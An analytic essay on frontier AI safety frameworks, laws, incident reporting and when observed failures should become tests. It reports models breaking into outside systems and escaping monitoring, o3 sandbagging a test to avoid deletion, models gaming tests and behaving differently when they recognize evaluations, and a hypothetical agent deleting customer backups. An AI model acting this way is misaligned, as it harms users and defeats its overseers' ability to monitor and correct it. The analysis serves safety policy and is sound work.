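OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last revised on April 15, 2025, lists what a risk needs to qualify for tracking. OpenAI tests for a tracked risk before each major release and prepares safeguards for the day a model crosses a set threshold. The risk has to meet all five conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from an AI capability to severe harm |
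| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it |

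Three categories qualified for full tracking by OpenAI: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI put five others on a second list of "research categories", which it studies but does not fully track. These include sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, and a model's tendency to undermine the safeguards placed on it.

OpenAI's "measurable" condition concerns what a model can do, not how often it fails. It does not require an incident, because OpenAI can test whether a model would help a novice make a known pathogen before anyone has tried. A hazard can therefore skip the "observed" stage of the six from report to rule, but it must be "quantified" before it is "written".

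The condition has a practical justification, because the company cannot apply a threshold consistently if no test can show whether a model has crossed it. But it also means that a very dangerous risk can stay off the main list because it is hard to study. The Ronan Point rule avoided this problem because it did not depend on how often explosions happen.

The second list makes the condition less strict. For example, if a model reaches a high level in any tracked category and can also act for long periods without human direction, that combination triggers a report on safeguards against misalignment. But OpenAI set no deadline for moving a research category to the tracked list or dropping it. It reviews the tracked list "periodically" or when it learns something significant.

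A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the analysis of each threat and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. As with the regression tests described earlier, the same company writes the rule, applies it and can change it.

### Categories added, demoted and dropped

OpenAI gave reasons for each change to its list in 2025, and Google DeepMind did so when it added a category that September:

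| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion | Its harms do not meet the definition of severe, and many need solutions at the level of society |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to research | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Split "model autonomy", tracking self-improvement and demoting the rest | Self-improvement is a distinct risk with its own tests, while the analysis of the other threats is immature |
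| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation | Its research had produced ways to identify and evaluate manipulation |

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows a drawback of requiring measurement. The company moved nuclear and radiological risks off its main list, even though it wrote that nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones and that it would therefore prioritize research on them. It also pointed to physical barriers that AI does little to remove, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The move may therefore be reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell whether the risk is small or only hard to test for.

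Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories, while others were worried, partly because OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Under the new text, OpenAI can release a model with "high" capability if it judges the safeguards sufficient. It can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it would have to announce the change, show that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

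Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Internal councils review the response when a model gets close to one. Persuasion and harmful manipulation overlap heavily, so the two companies assessed much the same hazard within five months and reached opposite conclusions. Anthropic had also considered persuasion, but left it out of its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because the capability was not yet understood well enough.

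Under that policy, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer decided whether safeguards were adequate, and the board approved changes to the text after consulting a trust of outsiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. It now publishes risk reports and plans to issue them every three to six months. The reports give the company a regular occasion to assess new failures, but describing a failure in a report does not by itself create a threshold.

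Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that all three companies have clear triggers and named decision-makers, but that the triggers are separated by type of hazard. They do not cover, for example, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, psychological harm that builds up in vulnerable users, or a model that copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself further. A new failure is most likely to be missed if it falls between two categories.

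### A threshold crossed before the rewrite

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test so far in the summer of 2026. The 2025 version has a "critical" level for models that introduce an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 it had not specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

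On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's slowdown to its models' intrusion into Hugging Face and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be at the critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and put its largest training run on hold. It also announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from December 2023, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

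The slowdown is evidence that a voluntary threshold can affect a company's behavior. But the rewrite did not come in time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, rated the model critical under the existing framework and described the stronger safeguards that this rating required. OpenAI therefore worked out the requirements for the critical level when it already had a model at that level.

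The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a more basic weakness, which is that safeguards that depend on an estimate of a model's capability fail when the estimate is too low. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It responded with a fixed monitoring requirement for its more capable models. Constantin reports that software now checks the internal activity behind every token (a word or part of a word) during these models' reinforcement learning, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

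People also have to apply such rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a month before the slowdown. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further than the 2025 text by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind aviation and nuclear engineers write. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it.

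### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new text and their reasons. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction.

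The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, taking serious incidents and near misses into account. This is the clearest legal route for an observed failure to become a category of risk that developers have to assess.

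The laws have already changed which risks OpenAI covers. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that explains how OpenAI meets both sets of rules. The document lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks, 13 months after OpenAI dropped persuasion and demoted most forms of autonomy. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach.

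Harmful manipulation is on the list but still has no threshold. OpenAI defines three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for this one, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it, since many of the harms come from coordinated campaigns. This is plausible, because a single message from such a campaign can look harmless. But without a threshold, no test result for manipulation can stop a release. The tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

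Both sets of rules also require developers to report incidents to a public authority:

| Incident | Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | SB 53 | 24 hours |
| Other critical safety incident | SB 53 | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU Code | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | EU Code | 5 days |
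| Death of a person | EU Code | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | EU Code | 15 days |

Under the Code, developers then update the authorities at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Both rules count time from when the developer learns of the problem, so they would not have made Anthropic find its January 2026 intrusion sooner.

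An incident can also force a developer to revisit its assessment of a model. OpenAI commits to updating its report to the EU if a serious incident undermines the grounds for accepting the model's risks. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It reviews the whole framework at least every 12 months and considers incidents at other companies as part of this review.

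### Failures below the thresholds

The four failures whose delays were compared earlier would fare differently under these rules:

| Failure | Severe enough for OpenAI's 2025 framework? | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | No | No | Only if it contributes to serious harm |
| A user's death after harmful chatbot answers | No | Normally no | Yes, if the model contributed |
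| Gaming of tests | No | Only if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | No, unless serious harm follows |
| Agents entering outside systems | No, although OpenAI tracks hacking ability | Only if someone is hurt, or the model deceives its developer as above | Yes, if the breach is serious |

SB 53 covers a death or injury mainly when it results from a loss of control, stolen or altered model weights, or a catastrophe, so it leaves out most harm to individual users. The Code sets a much lower threshold, but someone has to establish that the model contributed to the harm, which families and companies dispute in court. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable whether the Act applies to unreleased models that break into other companies' systems.

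The words "single incident" exclude another large class of rare failures. Suppose a failure seriously injures one person in every 10 million conversations. In a billion conversations, it would injure 100 people, twice the threshold in SB 53, but in 100 separate incidents. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable similarly makes it harder for slow, scattered harms to qualify.

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. A framework that covered every failure would probably give each one less scrutiny. The weakness is that these other measures have no published threshold. Before April 2025, sycophancy was among the harms left to them.

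From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." It requires no such review of the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident," so the legislature would have to amend the law to add a new kind of failure.

### European standards and their missed dates

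Formal standards are meant to supply the technical detail that the AI Act leaves out. The Act has a separate set of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run power grids. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. The Eurocodes play a similar role for builders.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and its electrical engineering counterpart, CENELEC, to write these standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they shortened their procedure so that a draft that passes its public enquiry vote can be published without a second, formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

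The EU then delayed parts of the law to fit the standards. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The amendment postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the start date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

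Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the duties required, and many would have paid for work that the final standards made useless. But the longer the duties are postponed, the more existing systems will be exempt from them. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, though the rule is stricter for systems used by public authorities.

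None of this delays the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. For those models, the Code of Practice takes the place of a formal standard. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, which suggests a body outside the usual committees can write a first version much faster. But the Code is less specific than a standard and leaves each company to set its own risk tiers.

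### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments and explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, four months after the signing. By comparison, FERC gave NERC 18 months to write the planning standard for solar storms, but FERC could make that standard binding on every large power company.

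Four months is enough time to write down practices that the companies already share, such as who approves a release or who investigates an incident. It is probably too short to develop tests for failures that nobody can yet measure. Outside auditors could still help by checking whether a company follows the practices it has written down. In early 2026, for example, it would have been useful for an auditor to ask which test runs had monitoring.

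### Learning from medicine and aviation

Regulators have little evidence to work from when only the worst incidents are reported. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose adverse-event reporting, in which a public body collects structured reports of harm and near misses once a product is in use. Health agencies have used it for decades to find dangers that trials of drugs and medical devices missed.

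Rare failures are the strongest argument for such a system. A few thousand clean tests cannot rule out a one-in-a-million failure, but among hundreds of millions of users, some will encounter it. Many current AI risks also depend on context, so a hospital or a law firm may see a failure that the developer never does. Gailmard and colleagues argue that regulators now know much less about AI risks than the companies they oversee, and that better evidence could show where existing powers, such as product recalls, are enough.

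One objection is that important reports would be lost among minor ones. If one in 100,000 of a chatbot's 500 million weekly users filed a report, the agency would receive 5,000 a week. At half an hour each (both rates are invented), reading them would take about 63 full-time staff. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of only $10 million for 2024. Gailmard and colleagues therefore propose starting with two tiers. Companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while reports of lesser harms would be voluntary.

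Companies may also fail to report, especially if a report can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine industries and found that few both encourage learning and punish fault successfully. American aviation separates the two. Pilots and other staff send voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, while the aviation regulator keeps its enforcement powers. NASA can guarantee anonymity, and people who report receive some protection from liability.

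Aviation's near-miss reporting may be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots see near misses, and each has a personal reason to want safer flights. Only a few people at a handful of companies can see what a model does in an internal test, and it is difficult to stay anonymous in a group that small. AI also needs reports from many other groups, including users, doctors and the owners of affected systems. Wei and Heim cite pesticide incident reporting, to which farm workers, poison control centers, hospitals and state governments all contribute.

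Events in September 2026 showed how voluntary disclosure works. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. The company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

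Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for reporting problems internally. Other developers can use the six reports to check their own models for the same behavior. But OpenAI chooses what to include, and it adopted the process only after outsiders had found an incident it had known about but not disclosed. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* has since called for common reporting protocols.

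Trade secrets are another obstacle. A good incident report describes how the company trained and tested the model, and Gailmard and colleagues note that companies already use trade secrecy to withhold information that regulators need. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law and having the state publish only anonymized summaries. This protects the companies, but a summary may be too vague for another developer to build a test from.

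Even a well-run reporting system cannot measure how common a failure is. In a hypothetical example, model A has 100 million users and 200 reports, and model B has 10 million users and 50 reports. B has 2.5 times as many reports per user. But if A's users report one failure in ten and B's report one in two, A fails twice as often per user. Reports can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, but developers have to estimate its rate by other means.

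Mengesha wants companies to plan for failures before anyone reports them. In the proposed registry, a public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file what they would do in each and what would trigger that response. Reviewers could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. Companies have reason to resist because a precise public trigger limits their freedom to decide later. The registry would also depend on someone imagining the right scenarios, so it would work best with real incidents to draw on.

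## When an observed AI failure should become a test or a requirement

The thresholds in company frameworks and laws leave out most of the AI failures seen so far. A developer that sees a model fail can still take smaller steps, such as logging the failure, which need less evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want the rigor of an assessment to match the decision it supports, based on how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices and whether people could recover from it. A law therefore needs more evidence than a log entry, because a mistaken law can bind every developer for years and a worthless log entry wastes only an hour.

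### Four levels of response

| Level | Evidence it should require | Cost | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged report | One credible account, with the date, the model version and any records | Up to a few hours of staff time | Close the entry |
| Regression test | Someone has reproduced the failure, in real use or in a simulation | Days of work, plus computing and false alarms | Rewrite or drop the test |
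| Tracked category in a safety framework | A plausible path to serious harm, and either a measurement good enough for a threshold or a deadline for producing one | Permanent staff, outside testing, delayed releases | Revise the framework and give reasons |
| Binding requirement | Serious harm that voluntary measures have not prevented, and a remedy that works under every likely explanation of the failure | Compliance by every developer, plus enforcement | Amend the law, which can take years |

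The first level follows published proposals by Wei and Heim and by Gailmard and colleagues to record near misses as well as harm. At the third level, the path to harm and the measurement come from OpenAI's 2025 framework. The deadline is an inference from the fact that the framework sets none for its research categories.

The evidence for the other two levels is inferred from the engineering cases. Arup's formula for swaying bridges was useful even though the explanation behind it was wrong or incomplete, so a developer should not have to explain a failure before testing for it. The rule that followed the Ronan Point collapse worked without an estimate of how often accidents happen because it limited the damage from any accident. A failure can also skip levels. For example, tests of whether AI models would help with biological weapons came before any known incident.

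A logged report is most useful if it prompts a search for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A search like this is possible only if the developer has kept its records and someone can describe what to look for.

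### Weighing action against waiting

For any of the four levels, the developer or regulator can compare acting now with waiting for a set period. It should act now if:

H − L > C

H is the expected harm that the measure would prevent during the wait. C is the cost of having the measure in place during that time. L is the value of what we would learn by waiting, counting only lessons that would come too late if the measure were already in force. No AI framework contains this formula, but the same trade-off recurred in the engineering cases.

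L depends mostly on how easy the measure is to reverse. If engineers can rewrite a test in a day, they can adopt it now and improve it as they learn, so L is close to zero. A law is harder to reverse, so L can be larger than C. L is also small when nobody is studying the problem, because people then learn little by waiting. The Baltimore harbor committee, for example, discussed the Key Bridge for years without an assessment, so L was close to zero.

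Suppose a company's AI agent works on customers' computers (all the figures here are invented). When the disk fills up in the middle of a task, the agent sometimes deletes the customer's backups to make room. The agent runs 10 million sessions a week, the disk fills up in 1 session out of 10,000, and the agent then deletes backups 2% of the time, which comes to 20 deletions a week. If each deletion costs the customer $5,000 on average, customers lose $100,000 a week.

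When the first complaint arrives, the company knows none of this. It estimates a 5% chance that the complaint points to a repeatable failure on this scale. Logging the complaint costs $100. If the entry would then help engineers halve the losses one week sooner, saving $50,000, its expected value is 5% of that, or $2,500.

After a second complaint, an engineer fills the disk of a test machine and runs the agent 500 times. The agent deletes the backups in 10 runs, so a single run would not have reproduced the failure 98% of the time. The company makes this scenario a regression test and retrains the agent, which halves the failure rate. The work costs $50,000 a quarter, and delaying it by a quarter would have cost customers $650,000.

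A tracked category for destructive actions would cost $2 million a quarter, including its own staff, outside testing and a threshold for blocking releases. For this failure alone, it would prevent 80% of the remaining losses, or $520,000, which is too little to justify the cost. But the log now contains five other destructive failures of the same size, and the company has halved the losses from those too. Across all six, the category would prevent $3.12 million in losses. Another quarter of study would help the company choose a better threshold, which is worth $500,000.

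Two other developers, each with as many customers, have done nothing about the same six failures, which cost their customers $62.4 million a year in total. A legislature is considering a bill that would require a particular training method, based on a theory of why agents delete files. The legislature expects the bill to prevent half the losses, after allowing for the chance that the theory is wrong. There is a 40% chance that another year of research would disprove the theory, and a mistaken law would waste $50 million before the legislature could repeal it, so L is $20 million. An alternative bill would require software that keeps a recoverable copy of everything an agent deletes. The software works regardless of why agents delete files, so the chance of a mistake is only 5% and L is $2.5 million.

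| Measure | Wait | H | L | H − L | C | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Week | $2,500 | 0 | $2,500 | $100 | Yes |
| Regression test | Quarter | $650,000 | 0 | $650,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Category, for one failure | Quarter | $520,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $2 million | No |
| Category, for six failures | Quarter | $3.12 million | $500,000 | $2.62 million | $2 million | Yes |
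| Law requiring a training method | Year | $31.2 million | $20 million | $11.2 million | $15 million | No |
| Law requiring recoverable copies | Year | $31.2 million | $2.5 million | $28.7 million | $15 million | Yes |

The lower levels are less sensitive to bad estimates. If the average loss were $500 instead of $5,000, the log entry and the test would still be worth their cost, but the category and both laws would not.

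The formula suits losses that money can compensate for. OpenAI's 2025 framework would exclude the backup failure whatever the result, because the losses are far below its threshold for severe harm. For deaths, some industries set a limit instead of weighing costs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer whose views it doesn't necessarily share. The engineer writes that the highest risk oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. Companies don't start operations that could cause a catastrophe unless they can guarantee the required level of safety.

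### The case for early entry

Regression tests take little effort, and AI systems reach people quickly. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update within days, so a standards committee that took a month to consider such a failure would have been too late to affect it.

All copies of a model also share its flaws. A mistake in one bridge design usually doesn't affect bridges by other designers, but if 1,000 companies use the same model, a change that triggers a flaw, such as a software update that fills up disks, can affect them all on the same day. Test environments can share flaws too. All four intrusions that Anthropic found happened in tests built by one partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. However, a single repair can also reach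 every copy of a model.

A test for an observed failure should be adopted early and also run early in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened long before release. A regression test that runs only just before release would miss such failures.

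### The case against

A test built from one incident may cover little more than that incident. In November 2026, an independent researcher tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of honeypots, tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model almost never cheated on most of them, but did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, someone who had seen only the honeypot scores would have thought the cheating problem was nearly solved.

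Tests can also raise false alarms. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests than in the real work. A developer that blocked a release because of such a score might delay a model that behaves acceptably in use. Safeguards can raise false alarms too. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

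The more tests a suite has, the more likely it is that at least one will raise a false alarm. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. If a suite had 212 independent tests that could each block a release, and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%. Staff who see false alarms before most releases will probably start to ignore the alarms.

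A crowded test suite also takes time from other work. METR had 10 business days of access to run its own tests on the model, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of development are putting pressure on evaluators. A developer could keep the suite smaller by giving each regression test a review date, as ISO does for its standards, and merging tests that always give the same result.

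Early rules can address the wrong mechanism, as the earlier cases showed. Anthropic at first treated its models' intrusions mainly as an operational failure. A law written that week might have required only a secure test environment, without addressing the models' tendency to continue despite evidence that their targets were real. This is a reason to delay laws, but there is much less reason to delay tests, because engineers can correct them a week later.

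### Models can respond to tests

A model can change in response to a test, unlike waves, which don't change when engineers publish a standard. Bridge designs can also adapt to the rules, but more slowly. Over decades, designers of suspension bridges made decks ever thinner because no rule required them to check how a thin deck moved in the wind. An AI model can adapt to its tests in a single round of training.

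One route is leakage, in which test questions or descriptions of tests end up in training data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of well-known benchmarks as one way models recognize a test. A model may not need to see the questions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of testing procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A published incident report could have a similar effect, since it describes the situation that a regression test recreates.

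Developers can also cause the problem by training a model to pass a particular test. The engineer in MIRI's essay distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tire. Training against a test for deception may make a model honest, but it may instead teach the model to deceive in ways the test doesn't detect, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

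Models can recognize tests they have never seen. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

The 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, or even that it was convinced it was in a test. The figure is also hard to interpret without the rate for real work, because if a model wonders about being tested just as often with real users, the thought cannot make it behave better in tests than in use. Some models state that they are in a simulation when they are in real use, according to UK AISI's investigation of how Claude Mythos 5 came to attack real people during a test. Partly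 for this reason, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result can be biased in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the model may behave well because of this, or badly because it has concluded that its actions have no consequences.

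Experiments disagree on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. When peralice added a line to a honeypot saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they told models only that they were being evaluated. Telling them what the test measured had a large effect, positive if the description was correct and negative if it was wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

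These results may be compatible. The line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint rather than to being told it was in a test. If so, regression tests are especially vulnerable to this problem, because they copy known failures and a capable model can often guess their purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by a policy research group, describes a model acting on what it believed was at stake. OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that models with high scores on a chemistry test would be deleted, so it worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score.

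Developers don't always report how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

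After the Mythos 5 incident, newer models behaved better in reconstructions of it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. A model could therefore pass a regression test for either reason.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking whether a piece of evidence would also support the opposite claim. In the backup example, suppose retraining is equally likely to have fixed the agent or to have only taught it to recognize the test. If a fixed agent passes 95% of the time and a test-aware one passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the agent is fixed from 50% to only 51%. If the test is so realistic that a test-aware agent passes 10% of the time, a pass raises that chance to 90%.

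### Remedies

The simplest protection against leaks is to hold back some variants of a test. For the backup failure, the developer could use the full disk in training but keep secret a version in which the agent runs out of cloud storage or hits a spending limit. If the agent passes the known version but fails the secret ones, it has learned to handle the full disk but not the general problem. Secrecy makes the test harder for outsiders to check, and a variant loses its value once the developer has used its results to adjust the model several times. Held-out variants also don't help if the model can recognize when it is being tested.

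Evaluators can make tests harder to distinguish from real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They also measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does before releases, makes tests even harder to distinguish from real use.

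Researchers can also change the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment with a model trained to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its internal activations, the researchers made it behave in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators usually can't do this because they lack access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need such access, and in September it went on to propose embedding evaluators in AI companies with the same access as employees.

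Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it finds a failure only after it has happened. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits by people who try to make the model misbehave. Hsu and Arnesen add that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Combining these methods is sensible because they miss different failures, but monitoring may be getting weaker too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are eroding, some faster than AISI expected.

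### How far engineering practice carries over

Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing a system's environment to arguing that the finished system is safe. Machine learning makes it hard to specify how a system works and to verify that it works that way, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its answers. General-purpose models make the earlier steps hard too, because the developer doesn't know what customers will use them for. The US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but it approves software only as part of a particular airplane. By that logic, some AI requirements should apply to the application rather than the model, since a hospital's scheduling tool and a coding agent may run on the same model and need different rules.

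Bloomfield and Rushby also conclude that random tests and attempts to provoke failures give "very low confidence", and that everyday methods don't scale up to critical systems. One critical target they cite is a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this through tests alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A million copies of a model could together run for that many hours in about four months, which no aircraft maker could match. But the runs would cover only the conditions the testers had thought of, and a new version might replace the model before the runs finished.

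The engineering practice that carries over best is protection that does not depend on understanding the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simpler components that check or limit what the main system does. The software that keeps copies of deleted files is a guard. It works even if the agent recognizes every test, and engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. It would not help against irreversible harm, such as an agent sending confidential files to a stranger. A guard against that would have to recognize confidential files and stop the agent before it sent them.

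Numerical limits carry over less well. The reliability engineer writes that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission, far above what a refinery would tolerate. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by self-driving vehicles than of deaths caused by human drivers. Developers therefore can't simply copy a limit from another industry, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the choice social and political.

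The engineer is more pessimistic and thinks that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. Refineries have decades of failure data and detailed causal models, whereas AI companies have benchmarks. The engineer cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 to 10%, and argues that a mature industry would halt at once and that governments should agree not to build such systems yet. The survey figure is opinion, not failure data, so it cannot support a calculation like the one for backups. But a chance a thousand times smaller would still be far above the limits that industries set for much smaller disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby share the doubts about current tests but put more effort into guards, backup systems and recovery plans. Their approach suits failures that people can survive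 and learn from, including all the AI failures compared earlier.

The essay describes how mature industries tell decision-makers the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all planned measures. This practice would be useful at every level. In the backup example, the six failures would still cost the first company's customers $780,000 a quarter after the company adopted the tracked category. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published such a concrete estimate for its own work. Anthropic's risk reports now come closer, but they use ratings such as "low" instead of a number.
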